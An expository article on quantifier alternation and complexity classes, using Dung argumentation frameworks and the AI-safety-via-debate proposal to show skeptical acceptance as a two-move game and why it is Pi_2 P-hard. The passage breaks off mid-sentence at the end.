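# Alternating quantifiers in argumentation acceptance and in debates with a bounded number of rounds

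## Background: quantifiers as games, argumentation frameworks and AI debate

Quantifiers alternate when "there exists" and "for all" take turns in a statement, as in "for every lock there is a key that opens it". Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, uses the number of such turns as one measure of difficulty. The same measure applies in two otherwise largely unrelated fields, formal argumentation and AI safety. Formal argumentation studies which arguments a reasoner can hold together when some arguments attack others, and its standard model comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). In AI safety, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them debate a question before a judge who could not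 answer it alone. Whether an argument is accepted in every defensible position is a "for all, there exists" question, and a debate of two moves also has two quantifiers.

### Finding an answer and checking one

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of length n, it stops within n^k steps for some fixed k. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve, and theorists by convention call these problems efficiently solvable. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that this convention is coarse, since it counts a running time of n^100 as efficient. But it does separate methods that scale from methods that try every possibility. A graph with 100 nodes has 2^100 sets of nodes, about 10^30, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

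The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a certificate: a string of polynomial length that proves the answer correct to a polynomial-time checker. Take the question whether a graph has an independent set of k nodes, meaning k nodes with no edge between any two of them. Finding such a set may take a long search. Once somebody writes the k nodes down, the checker only has to look at each pair. With q for the input, x for the certificate and H for the checker, the answer is yes exactly when

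∃x H(q, x) = 1.

It makes no difference who supplied x. A liar can hand over a certificate and the check comes out the same.

Problems in coNP have short certificates for no-answers. For example, an independent set of k nodes refutes the claim "Every independent set in this graph has fewer than k nodes", but nobody knows a general way to prove the claim with a short certificate. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) also consider whether the largest independent set has exactly k nodes. An independent set of size k shows that the largest has at least k nodes, but showing that it has no more requires a claim about every larger set. The full statement therefore needs both quantifiers: there is a set S such that, for all sets S′, S is independent and has k nodes, and S′ is not an independent set of more than k nodes.

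### Two quantifiers as a game of two moves

The statement

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

describes a game. The first player writes x. The second player reads x and writes y. Then H computes the winner: 1 means that the first player has won, 0 that the second has. The statement is true exactly when some x beats every reply. If it is false, then every x has a reply y with H(q, x, y) = 0, and the second player can win whatever the first one does. So one of the two players can always force a win, and the truth value of the statement determines which.

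The order of the quantifiers matters because the second player sees the first player's move. Let x and y be single bits, and let H check only that y differs from x. "For all x there is y such that y differs from x" is true because the player who wants the check to succeed moves second and can choose the opposite bit. Swapping the quantifiers while keeping H the same gives "there is y such that for all x, y differs from x", which is false because that player must now choose first and the opponent can copy the bit. Some statements have the same truth value in either order. In the question about the largest independent set, the condition on S does not mention S′ and vice versa, so neither player benefits from seeing the other's choice.

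In general, a player needs a strategy, which is a rule giving a move for every sequence of moves the opponent may have made so far. The handbook chapter *Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2021) considers formulas in which every variable is either true or false and is bound by a quantifier. It states that such a formula is true exactly when the "there exists" player has a winning strategy, in which each move is a function of the opponent's earlier choices. For the true statement about two bits, the winning strategy is y = NOT x, which is a table with two rows, and any one play of the game uses only one of them.

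### The polynomial hierarchy

Adding more quantifiers gives more classes. Arora and Barak define Σ_k P as the class of problems for which some polynomial-time H makes the answer on q a yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, x_k) = 1,

with k quantifiers in turn and each string no longer than a fixed polynomial in the length of q. The class Π_k P has the same definition except that "for all" comes first. Negating a statement flips every quantifier, so the no-answers to a Π_k P problem are the yes-answers to a Σ_k P problem. An alternation is a switch from one quantifier to the other; level k therefore has k quantifiers and k − 1 alternations. Each level contains the ones below it, since one can always add a quantifier over a string that H ignores. The union of all the levels is the polynomial hierarchy.

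| Class | Quantifiers | A question in the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | none | Is this set of nodes independent? |
| NP = Σ_1 P | ∃ | Does the graph have an independent set of k nodes? |
| coNP = Π_1 P | ∀ | Does every independent set have fewer than k nodes? |
| Σ_2 P | ∃∀ | Can one fix the variables in X so that a formula holds whatever values the variables in Y take? |
| Π_2 P | ∀∃ | Does every shorter formula differ from this one on some assignment of values? |
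| PSPACE | polynomially many | Can the first player force a win in Go with a polynomial limit on turns? |

Within the hierarchy, k is fixed for all inputs. If the number of quantifiers can instead grow polynomially with the length of q, the resulting class is PSPACE, the problems solvable with polynomial memory. One direction of this equivalence is easy to show. A program can determine who wins a game by searching the tree of possible plays one line at a time, storing only the current line and what it has established so far at each point along it. The search may take exponentially many steps, but it needs only polynomial memory because each line has polynomial length.

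Theorists use reductions to compare problems within a class. A reduction from problem F to problem G is a polynomial-time translation that turns every yes-instance of F into a yes-instance of G and every no-instance into a no-instance. G is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. Deciding whether a quantified formula with k alternating blocks of variables is true is complete for Σ_k P when the first block is existential, and for Π_k P when it is universal. Hardness proofs usually start from these formulas. For example, a reduction from "for all, there exists" formulas to a new problem shows that the problem is hard for Π_2 P.

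Completeness shows how hard a problem is relative to others, but not that it is hard in absolute terms, because nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists even the separation of P from NP as a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental one in theoretical computer science. If P did equal NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. To see why, suppose the last quantifier is ∃x_k. With the earlier strings fixed, "there is an x_k that passes the check" is an NP question, so if P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm H′ answers it, and we can drop the last quantifier and use H′ as the check. A final "for all" can be removed the same way, since P = NP would make coNP equal to P as well. Repeating the step removes all k quantifiers. Arora and Barak also show that if Σ_i P = Π_i P for some i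 ≥ 1, every level above i collapses to level i. Most researchers believe that no such collapse occurs, and any claim that a problem "needs" its second quantifier rests on that belief.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

An argumentation framework is a finite set of arguments with a relation saying which argument attacks which. Dung also allowed infinite sets, but complexity questions only make sense for finite ones. The arguments have no inner structure, so only the pattern of attacks matters. Dung begins with a dispute between two men, I and A, whose countries are at war, about who is blocking negotiations. I blames A's government because it does not recognise I's government. A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either. I then says that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Call I's two arguments i₁ and i₂, and A's argument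 a. Then i₁ and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂. I has had the last word, so the definitions should make him the winner.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A conflict-free set is admissible if, for every argument that attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A conflict-free set is a stable extension if, for every argument outside it, some member attacks that argument. In the quarrel, the only preferred extension is {i₁, i₂}, which is also stable.

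Often there are several preferred extensions. In another of Dung's examples, the Nixon diamond, argument a is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and argument b is that he is no pacifist because he is a Republican. Each attacks the other. Now add two more:

- c: Nixon has no settled view on war, because he has never stated one. Both a and b attack c.
- d: A reporter should ask Nixon for his view on war, because he has one to give. Argument c attacks d.

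Seven sets are conflict-free: the empty set, the four single arguments, {a, d} and {b, d}. The sets {c} and {d} are not admissible, because c does not attack its attackers a and b, and d does not attack its attacker c. The admissible sets are therefore the empty set, {a}, {b}, {a, d} and {b, d}. The two largest, {a, d} and {b, d}, are the preferred extensions. Both are stable, because {a, d} attacks b and c, and {b, d} attacks a and c.

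*Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2002) gives the two standard ways to judge a single argument when the framework offers two positions. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one preferred extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to every one. Dvořák and Dunne recommend skeptical acceptance for situations that call for caution. In the example, a and b are accepted credulously but not skeptically, c is accepted in neither sense, and d is accepted in both. In {a, d}, a defends d against c, and in {b, d}, b does. As with the two bits, every choice has a reply, but no single reply works for all of them.

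Skeptical acceptance here always means membership in every preferred extension. Dung used "skeptical" differently, for the grounded extension, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds the arguments that these defend until there are no new ones. In the four-argument example, d belongs to every preferred extension but not to the grounded extension, which is empty because every argument has an attacker.

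Dung proves that every stable extension is preferred, but shows that the converse fails with a framework whose only argument attacks itself. Its only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks nothing. Dunne and Bench-Capon rule out self-attacks in their definition, but a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, has the same effect. If a framework has no stable extension, every argument vacuously belongs to all of them, so skeptical acceptance under stable semantics accepts every argument, which a cautious reasoner would not want. At least one preferred extension always exists, because the empty set is admissible and every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension. Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics therefore implies credulous acceptance.

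Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is in NP. An admissible set containing an argument proves that the argument belongs to some preferred extension, and a checker can go through the attacks on that set in polynomial time. Skeptical acceptance has no such obvious certificate and is Π_2^P-complete.

### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. In their game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, intended to be a human, reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The debaters learn by playing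 against copies of themselves, and a trained system can answer without holding the debate. The scheme's usefulness depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical, which is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

In the theory, a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge. A move is one message by one debater, and the transcript is all the messages of one debate. A debate of two moves is the game described above. A debate of k moves can decide problems at level k of the hierarchy if play is optimal, meaning that each side makes a winning move whenever one exists.

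"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches, the weather in February or other destinations such as Hawaii. The reason one destination is best lies in the whole tree of everything they could have said, and the transcript is only one path through it.

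If each of two moves is a message of 100 bits, there are 2^200 possible transcripts, about 10^60, and the judge reads only one. It doesn't matter who supplies a certificate, but the weight of a transcript depends on how well both players searched for the moves that do not appear in it. In the game with two bits, for example, suppose the first player writes 0 and the second writes 1. The second player may be one who always writes the opposite bit, or one who always writes 1 and would have lost if the first player had written 1. The judge sees the same transcript and declares the same winner in both cases. What does a judge gain by reading one path instead of the whole tree, and what must be true of the debaters, their training and the judge for that path to stand in for the rest?

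## Skeptical acceptance as a two-move game

An argument is skeptically accepted if it belongs to every preferred extension. This definition contains two quantifiers, the explicit "every" and one implicit in "preferred", which means that no admissible set strictly contains the extension. Writing out both quantifiers turns the question of whether an argument is accepted into a two-move game.

### Unfolding the definition

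Take a framework and an argument a. Call a set T strictly larger than S if T contains all of S and at least one more argument. Then a is skeptically accepted if and only if

for every admissible S without a, there is an admissible T strictly larger than S.

To prove this from left to right, suppose that a belongs to every preferred extension, and let S be an admissible set without a. Then S is not a preferred extension. Since the preferred extensions are the maximal admissible sets, some admissible set T strictly contains S.

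For the right-to-left direction, suppose that every admissible set without a is a proper subset of another admissible set, and let E be a preferred extension. If E lacked a, some admissible set would strictly contain E, and E would not be preferred. So E contains a.

It may seem odd that T does not have to contain a. The condition works because it covers every S. If T lacks a, then T is itself an admissible set without a, so there is a strictly larger admissible set again, and so on. A finite framework has room for only finitely many such steps, and the chain can stop only at a set that contains a. One can therefore skip the intermediate steps and say that a is skeptically accepted if and only if

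for every admissible S, there is an admissible T that contains both S and a.

This version also has a direct proof, which uses the fact that every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) derives this fact from a theorem of Dung's. In a finite framework, one can also keep enlarging the set until no larger admissible set exists. If a is skeptically accepted and S is admissible, then some preferred extension contains S. That extension also contains a, so it can serve as T. For the converse, let E be a preferred extension. Applying the condition with S = E gives an admissible T that contains E and a. No admissible set strictly contains E, so T = E, and a belongs to E.

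Thimm, Cerutti and Vallati (2021) state this version in *Skeptical Reasoning with Preferred Semantics in Abstract Argumentation without Computing Preferred Extensions*. They wanted to decide skeptical acceptance without the computationally demanding step of enlarging admissible sets until they are maximal. Their theorem also requires *a* to belong to at least one admissible set, but this already follows from the case where *S* is empty.

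### The game and its judge

Challenger denies that a is skeptically accepted, and Defender asserts it. Challenger names a set S. Defender reads S and names a set T. The judge then decides as follows:

1. If S contains a, or S is not admissible, Defender wins.
2. If S passes that test, and T is admissible and strictly larger than S, Defender wins.
3. In all other cases, Challenger wins.

Write q for the framework together with a, and let H(q, S, T) be 1 when Defender wins and 0 when Challenger does. The argument a is skeptically accepted exactly when

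∀S ∃T H(q, S, T) = 1.

The quantifiers here range over all sets of arguments. The judge's test of S enforces the restriction to admissible sets that do not contain a, because a Challenger who names any other set loses no matter what Defender does.

In a framework of n arguments, each move is a string of n bits, one per argument, showing which arguments are in the set. To test a set for admissibility, the judge goes through the list of attacks twice. On the first pass, the judge rejects the set if some attack has both ends in it, and marks every argument that the set attacks. On the second pass, the judge rejects the set if any attacker of a member is unmarked. There are at most n² attacks, and comparing S with T takes another n steps. H therefore runs in polynomial time, so skeptical acceptance is in Π_2 P.

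Dunne and Bench-Capon get the same result from a slightly different statement: for every set S, either S is not a preferred extension or a is in S. The "there exists" comes from the first option, because when S is admissible, a larger admissible set T certifies that S is not preferred. They also prove the problem complete for Π_2 P. Dvořák and Dunne describe the computation with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. Their procedure guesses a set without a and uses the oracle to check whether the set is a preferred extension. In the game, Challenger supplies the guess and Defender takes the oracle's role. Unlike the oracle, whose answers are correct by definition, Defender has to show T to the judge, who can check it.

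The players' names come from dialogue games that Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss, in which each turn is a single argument against the opponent's last one. Dunne and Bench-Capon report that in one well-known version for credulous acceptance, Challenger may need exponentially many moves to win. Here the game is short because each player moves once and names a whole set, but finding a good move may take a long search.

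Challenger's winning moves are exactly the preferred extensions without a, since those are the admissible sets without a that Defender cannot enlarge. If the rules instead required T to contain a, Challenger would have more winning moves. In the Nixon example, a is the argument that Nixon is a pacifist, and b is the argument that he is not. Suppose Challenger names {b}. Under the rules above, Defender wins by answering {b, d}, so Challenger would have won by naming {b, d} instead. If T had to contain a, {b} would already win, because b attacks a. The same first move can therefore have different winners under the two sets of rules, but optimal play always gives the same winner, because under both sets Defender can guarantee a win exactly when a is skeptically accepted.

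### Framework A: Defender has a reply to everything

Two frameworks of eight arguments illustrate the game. They differ in one attack, and both follow a pattern that Dvořák and Dunne use to translate logical formulas into frameworks.

| Argument | What it attacks in framework A | What it attacks in framework B |
|---|---|---|
| x | x′, c₁ | x′, c₁, c₂ |
| x′ | x, c₂ | x |
| y | y′, c₁ | y′, c₁ |
| y′ | y, c₂ | y′s opposite y, and c₂ |
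| c₁ | f | f |
| c₂ | f | f |
| f | b | b |
| b | b, y, y′ | b, y, y′ |

The arguments in framework A can be read as claims about two switches. Argument x is that the first switch is on, and x′ is that it is off. Arguments y and y′ are the same claims about the second switch. Argument c₁ is that both switches are off, so x and y attack it. Argument c₂ is that both are on, so x′ and y′ attack it. Argument f is that exactly one switch is on, so its two attackers are c₁ and c₂. The question is whether f is skeptically accepted.

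Argument b has no everyday meaning. It is in the framework so that Challenger can set the first switch but has to leave the second to Defender. It attacks itself, so no admissible set contains it. It also attacks y and y′, and the only other argument that attacks b is f, so an admissible set that contains y or y′ must also contain f. Without b, Challenger could name {x, y, c₂}, which has both switches on. This set would be admissible, and Defender could never add f to it because c₂ attacks f.

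Only five of the 256 sets of arguments are admissible. An admissible set that contains c₁ must also contain x′ to defend c₁ against x and, because b is unavailable, y′ to defend it against y. But y′ needs f for its own defence, and c₁ attacks f. So no admissible set contains c₁, and the same reasoning with x and y in place of x′ and y′ rules out c₂. An admissible set that contains f must contain x or y to defend f against c₁, and x′ or y′ to defend it against c₂. It cannot contain both x and x′, or both y and y′, so it must be {x, y′, f} or {x′, y, f}. An admissible set without f cannot contain y or y′, which leaves the empty set, {x} and {x′}.

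The preferred extensions are therefore {x, y′, f} and {x′, y, f}. Both contain f, so f is skeptically accepted, and Defender should be able to answer every move:

| Challenger names | Defender can answer |
|---|---|
| the empty set | {x, y′, f} or {x′, y, f} |
| {x} | {x, y′, f} |
| {x′} | {x′, y, f} |

Suppose Challenger names {x} and Defender answers {x, y′, f}. The judge finds no attacks among x, y′ and f. Their attackers are x′, y, b, c₁ and c₂. The set counter-attacks all five, since x attacks x′ and c₁, y′ attacks y and c₂, and f attacks b. It also strictly contains {x}, so Defender wins.

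Defender could also answer the empty set with {x}, which is admissible and larger. If T had to contain f, only the two sets in the table would work.

None of the other 125 sets without f is admissible. For instance, {x, y} fails because b attacks y and neither x nor y attacks b. If Challenger names one of these sets, the judge declares Defender the winner without looking at T.

Defender's reply has to depend on Challenger's move. The set {x, y′, f} is not a valid reply to {x′}, because it does not contain x′. Framework A encodes the statement that for every bit x there is a bit y that differs from it, and Defender's strategy is again to give y the opposite value.

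### Framework B: Challenger has a winning move

In framework B, x, rather than x′, attacks c₂. Argument c₂ now means that the first switch is off and the second is on, while c₁ still means that both are off. Together they cover both cases in which the first switch is off, so f means that the first switch is on. Defender controls only the second switch and therefore cannot make f true if Challenger turns the first one off.

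The six admissible sets are the empty set, {x}, {x′}, {x, f}, {x, y, f} and {x, y′, f}. The preferred extensions are {x, y, f}, {x, y′, f} and {x′}. Challenger wins by naming {x′}, which does not contain f.

Defender has no reply because no argument can be added to x′. Argument x conflicts with x′, and b attacks itself. Without x, defending f against c₁ requires y and defending it against c₂ requires y′, but y and y′ attack each other, so f cannot be added. Then neither y nor y′ can be added, since only f can protect them from b. That leaves c₁ and c₂, which cannot be added because nothing can defend c₁ against y or c₂ against y′.

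Without a Defender, the judge would have to establish this alone. There are seven arguments besides x′, so {x′} has 2^7 − 1 = 127 proper supersets, and a judge working by brute force would have to rule out all of them. The rule that T must contain f would cut the number to 64. Each argument added to the framework roughly doubles the work. Small cases can have shortcuts, as the argument about {x′} shows, but nobody knows a method that is fast in general. Checking whether a given set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that this holds even when the given set is empty, so the judge may have no fast way to check even a claim by Challenger that only the empty set is admissible.

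Challenger can also lose a winnable game in framework B. If Challenger names the empty set, Defender answers {x, f} and wins, although f is not skeptically accepted.

Challenger can keep f out only with an admissible set S that conflicts with every admissible set containing f. If some admissible set R contains f and neither R nor S attacks the other, Defender can answer with their union. Thimm and colleagues note that this union is admissible, since it has no internal attacks and each set defends its own members. If R does attack S, then S attacks R back, because S has to defend its members; *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* proves a lemma to this effect. The set {x′} wins for Challenger in framework B because every admissible set that contains f also contains x, which x′ attacks. It does not win in framework A because {x′, y, f} contains f and does not conflict with {x′}.

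Some winning moves are much easier for a judge to recognise than {x′}. *On Algorithmic Shortcuts for Skeptical Preferred Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Bengel, Sander and Thimm, 2026) collects conditions that settle whether some arguments are skeptically accepted without a search through all preferred extensions. The simplest case for Challenger is an admissible set that attacks the argument. Some preferred extension contains that set and, being conflict-free, excludes the argument.

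Bengel and colleagues introduce a condition that also covers cases where no admissible set attacks the argument. In their example, argument q has one attacker, which also attacks itself. Only one other argument attacks this attacker, so it is q's only possible defender. This defender and a fourth argument attack each other. The set containing only the fourth argument does not attack q, but it rules out q's defender, and a judge can see this from the attacks alone. Framework B is harder. The set {x′} does not attack f, and it leaves f a possible defender against each objection, y against c₁ and y′ against c₂. But Defender cannot have both, which a judge can see only by looking at combinations of arguments.

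### Problems with no moves, one move and two moves

Defender gets a move because preferred extensions must be maximal. If the question were whether a belongs to every admissible set, Challenger could always win by naming the empty set. Dvořák and Dunne list that problem as trivial, since the answer is no for every argument in every framework.

Dunne and Bench-Capon classify nine problems about finite frameworks. The number of moves that each one needs matches the class in which they place it:

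| Question | Moves before the judge decides | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is S admissible? | None | In P |
| Is S a stable extension? | None | In P |
| Does a stable extension exist? | One: whoever says yes names it | NP-complete |
| Is a in some stable extension? | One: Defender names it | NP-complete |
| Is a in some preferred extension? | One: Defender names an admissible set with a | NP-complete |
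| Is a in every stable extension? | One: Challenger names a stable extension without a | coNP-complete |
| Is S a preferred extension? | One: whoever says no names a larger admissible set | coNP-complete |
| Is a in every preferred extension? | Two: Challenger names S, Defender names T | Π_2 P-complete |
| Is every preferred extension stable? | Two: Challenger names S, Defender names T | Π_2 P-complete |

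The two-move game becomes a test of credulous acceptance if Challenger has to start with the empty set and T must contain a. Any admissible set containing a is a certificate for credulous acceptance. In both frameworks, Defender can show that f is credulously accepted by naming {x, y′, f}.

After Challenger chooses a set S, the rest of the game checks whether S is preferred. The judge can test whether S is admissible without help, so the only open question is whether a larger admissible set contains S. Defender tries to find one to show that S is not preferred.

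Under stable semantics, Challenger names a stable extension without a. Defender cannot answer with a larger conflict-free set, because a stable extension attacks every argument outside it. The judge can verify that the set is stable by checking the attacks, without comparing it with any of its supersets.

In framework B, the set {x′} attacks only x, so it is not stable and the judge would reject it. The stable extensions are {x, y, f} and {x, y′, f}, which both contain f. So f is skeptically accepted under stable semantics but not under preferred semantics, where {x′} is an extension that does not contain f.

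Challenger can also have no legal move. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) gives a framework of eight arguments with 22 conflict-free sets, eight admissible sets and no stable extension. Under stable semantics, Defender wins for every argument, including two that attack themselves. Under preferred semantics, Defender wins only for the argument h. Challenger can name four admissible sets without h, and Defender can answer each of them by adding h.

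Dunne and Bench-Capon call a framework coherent if every preferred extension is stable. The game for coherence is nearly the same as the one for skeptical acceptance. Challenger names an admissible set that is not stable, instead of one without a, and Defender again has to name a larger admissible set. Framework A is coherent. In framework B, Challenger wins this game too by naming {x′}. Dunne and Bench-Capon note that skeptical acceptance drops to coNP for frameworks known to be coherent. Preferred and stable extensions are then the same sets, so Challenger can name a stable extension without a, and the judge needs no reply from Defender.

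## Why the second quantifier cannot be removed

The two-move game places skeptical acceptance in Π_2 P, but it doesn't rule out a game that settles the question in one move, for example by having Defender give the judge a short proof that an argument belongs to every preferred extension. In 2002, Dunne and Bench-Capon gave strong evidence that no such game exists. They showed how to turn any "for all, there exists" formula into a framework in which one particular argument is skeptically accepted exactly when the formula is true, which makes skeptical acceptance hard for Π_2 P.

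### From a formula to a framework

The reduction starts from a formula Φ(X, Y), where X and Y are lists of true-or-false variables. The formula combines these variables with "and", "or" and "not", and "not" applies only to single variables. The question is whether, for every setting of the X variables, some setting of the Y variables makes Φ true. The reduction has to run in polynomial time, so it copies the structure of the formula into a pattern of attacks rather than trying every setting.

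Each variable z becomes two literal arguments, z ("z is true") and z′ ("z is false"), which attack each other. Each "and" or "or" in the formula is a gate whose inputs are literals or other gates. An "or" gate becomes an argument that the gate is false. Every input attacks this argument, since one true input makes the gate true. An "and" gate becomes an argument that the gate is true, and for each input, the claim that the input is false attacks this argument. The output gate needs an argument g that the whole formula is true, so an "or" output gate gets g as an extra argument.

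Dunne and Bench-Capon illustrate this with the formula ((x₁ or x₂ or y₁) and y₂) or (not x₂ and not y₂), which has four gates:

| Gate | Argument | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or y₁ | p: this part is false | x₁, x₂, y₁ |
| (x₁ or x₂ or y₁) and y₂ | q: this part is true | p, y₂′ |
| not x₂ and not y₂ | r: this part is true | x₂, y₂ |
| the whole formula | s: the formula is false | q, r |
| the whole formula | g: the formula is true | s |

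Suppose y₂ is true and the other three variables are false. None of p's attackers is in the set, so p goes in. Then p attacks q, and y₂ attacks r. This leaves s without an attacker in the set, so s goes in and attacks g. The result is {x₁′, x₂′, y₁′, y₂, p, s}, and the formula is false under this setting. If y₁ is also true, it attacks p, so q goes in and attacks s. Then g goes in, and the result is {x₁′, x₂′, y₁, y₂, q, g}.

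The same procedure works for any formula because the gates contain no cycles. Once the literals are fixed, one can go through the gates from the inputs to the output and add each gate argument that has no attacker in the set. Every full setting of the variables therefore gives exactly one preferred extension. This extension is also stable, and it contains g exactly when the setting makes Φ true.

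This framework does not yet encode "for all X there is Y". That statement holds in the example, because setting y₁ and y₂ to true makes Φ true whatever x₁ and x₂ are. But g is not skeptically accepted, because the first of the two sets above is a preferred extension that does not contain g. Challenger can win by choosing values for the Y variables that make Φ false, even though "for all X there is Y" gives that choice to the other side. In this framework, g is skeptically accepted only if Φ is true under every setting of all the variables, which is a condition with only one quantifier.

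### The control arguments

Dunne and Bench-Capon add three control arguments, C₁, C₂ and C₃, to take the Y variables away from Challenger. C₁ attacks C₂, C₂ attacks C₃, and C₃ attacks C₁. Argument g attacks all three, and C₁ attacks every Y-literal.

No admissible set contains a control argument. C₃ attacks C₁, so a set containing C₁ would have to attack C₃, and only C₂ and g do that. But C₁ attacks C₂, and g attacks C₁, so neither can be in the same set as C₁. The same reasoning rules out C₂ and C₃. Since C₃ cannot be in the set, only g can defend a Y-literal against C₁, so any admissible set that contains a Y-literal must also contain g.

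Challenger wants to keep g out, and so can now set only the X variables. Defender can set the Y variables, but only in a way that makes g acceptable, and this requires Φ to be true. To defend a gate argument, an admissible set must contain, for each attacker, a literal or a gate argument from further down in the formula, which needs a defence of its own. This chain ends at literals, which fix the value of the gate however the remaining variables are set. So an admissible set can contain g only if its literals make Φ true.

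For a fixed assignment to the X variables, let S contain the corresponding X-literals and every gate argument that these literals alone determine. This set is admissible, and there are two cases.

If some setting of the Y variables makes Φ true, one can add its literals to S, along with the gate arguments that follow from them. One of these gate arguments, g, defends the Y-literals against C₁ and attacks the other two control arguments. The enlarged set attacks everything outside it, so it is a stable extension containing g. S is not preferred, because this larger admissible set contains it.

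If no setting of the Y variables makes Φ true, no admissible set that contains S can contain g. Without g, such a set cannot contain any Y-literal either. S already has a literal for each X variable, so no other X-literal can be added, and the remaining gate arguments depend on Y-literals that cannot be added. Since nothing can be added to S, it is a preferred extension that does not contain g. It is not stable, because nothing in it attacks the control arguments.

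It remains to check that no other preferred extension leaves g out. Every preferred extension contains a literal for each X variable, and so corresponds to a setting of those variables. If both x and x′ were missing, one could add either, since each defends itself against the other. A preferred extension that lacks g contains no Y-literals, so it lies inside the set S for its setting. This is possible only in the second case, because in the first a larger admissible set contains S. Therefore g belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every setting of X has a setting of Y that makes Φ true.

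The translation also runs in polynomial time. It creates two arguments per variable, one per gate, at most one extra argument for the output, and three control arguments.

Dunne and Bench-Capon state their main theorem for coherence, the property that every preferred extension is stable, and derive the result for skeptical acceptance as a corollary. They use the same framework for both proofs. If the formula is true, every preferred extension is stable and contains g. If it is false, at least one preferred extension is not stable and does not contain g.

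### A version with one blocker

Dvořák and Dunne give a shorter reduction for the case where Φ is a list of clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and Φ is true when all its clauses are. Deciding the truth of "for all, there exists" formulas remains Π_2 P-complete when Φ has this form. Each clause becomes an argument that the clause is false, and the literals in the clause attack it. The clause arguments attack the output argument. A single blocker replaces the ring. It attacks itself and every Y-literal, and the output argument attacks it. Dunne and Bench-Capon could not use this blocker because their definition excludes self-attacks.

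Frameworks A and B from the previous section come from this reduction. Their clause arguments are c₁ and c₂, f is the output argument, and b is the blocker. In framework A, x and y attack c₁, while x′ and y′ attack c₂, so the framework encodes

for all x there is y: (x or y) and (not x or not y).

In framework B, x rather than x′ attacks c₂, which gives

for all x there is y: (x or y) and (x or not y).

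The table shows the value of each formula for every setting and, where the formula is true, the corresponding preferred extension:

| x | y | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true: {x, y, f} |
| true | false | true: {x, y′, f} | true: {x, y′, f} |
| false | true | true: {x′, y, f} | false |
| false | false | false | false |

For each value of x, formula A is true in at least one row, so the quantified statement holds and f is skeptically accepted. Formula B is false in both rows where x is false, so Challenger wins framework B by naming {x′}.

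### What a one-move game would imply

Suppose Defender could always prove skeptical acceptance with a single polynomial-length message that a polynomial-time judge could check. Skeptical acceptance would then be in NP, and so would every problem in Π_2 P, because they all reduce to it. Since Π_2 P contains coNP, NP would contain coNP too, which would make the two classes equal and collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its first level. For instance, every graph with no independent set of k nodes would have a short certificate proving that it has none.

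Letting Challenger make the single move doesn't help. If Challenger could refute every false claim of skeptical acceptance with one message that the judge could check without a reply, all of Π_2 P would lie inside coNP. But Π_2 P also contains NP, so again NP would equal coNP.

Both arguments depend on the limit on message length. Without it, Defender could win in one move by listing a reply for every setting of the X variables. With 50 such variables, that list would have 2^50 entries, about 10^15.

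This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and many frameworks may be easier. Dunne and Bench-Capon note that a random framework, in which each possible attack is present independently with the same fixed probability, has a stable extension with probability approaching 1 as the number of arguments grows. They left open whether the probability of coherence also approaches 1. If it does, the one-move game described next is sufficient for almost all of these frameworks.

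### When one move is enough

In a coherent framework, Challenger only has to name a stable extension that excludes the argument, so skeptical acceptance is in coNP. Other researchers had concluded from hardness results for related logics that skeptical reasoning under preferred semantics is needlessly complex. Dunne and Bench-Capon reply that this conclusion may be too pessimistic when the framework is guaranteed to be coherent.

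One such guarantee that is easy to check is the absence of odd cycles. A cycle is a chain of attacks that leads back to the argument where it started, and it is odd if it has an odd number of attacks. A self-attack is a cycle of length one. Dunne and Bench-Capon note that every framework without odd cycles is coherent.

Suppose a preferred extension E is not stable, and let U be the arguments outside E that E does not attack. Every argument in U must have an attacker in U, since otherwise E would defend it and adding it to E would give a larger admissible set. Because U is finite, tracing attackers backwards eventually leads to a group of arguments in U that are all connected to each other by chains of attacks and have no attackers in the rest of U. If every cycle in this group had even length, we could split the group into two parts with attacks only between them. Each part would attack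 all its attackers in the other, so adding either part to E would give a larger admissible set, which contradicts E being preferred. The group must therefore contain an odd cycle.

This test can miss coherent frameworks. For example, framework A is coherent even though b attacks itself. There is probably no efficient test that identifies every coherent framework, because deciding coherence is itself Π_2 P-complete. Checking whether the one-move game gives the right answer can therefore be as hard as deciding skeptical acceptance. In framework B, which is not coherent, the one-move game gives the wrong answer.

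Removing odd cycles also leaves the other quantifier in place. Dvořák and Dunne list skeptical acceptance as coNP-complete for frameworks without odd cycles. Some other restrictions make it solvable in polynomial time:

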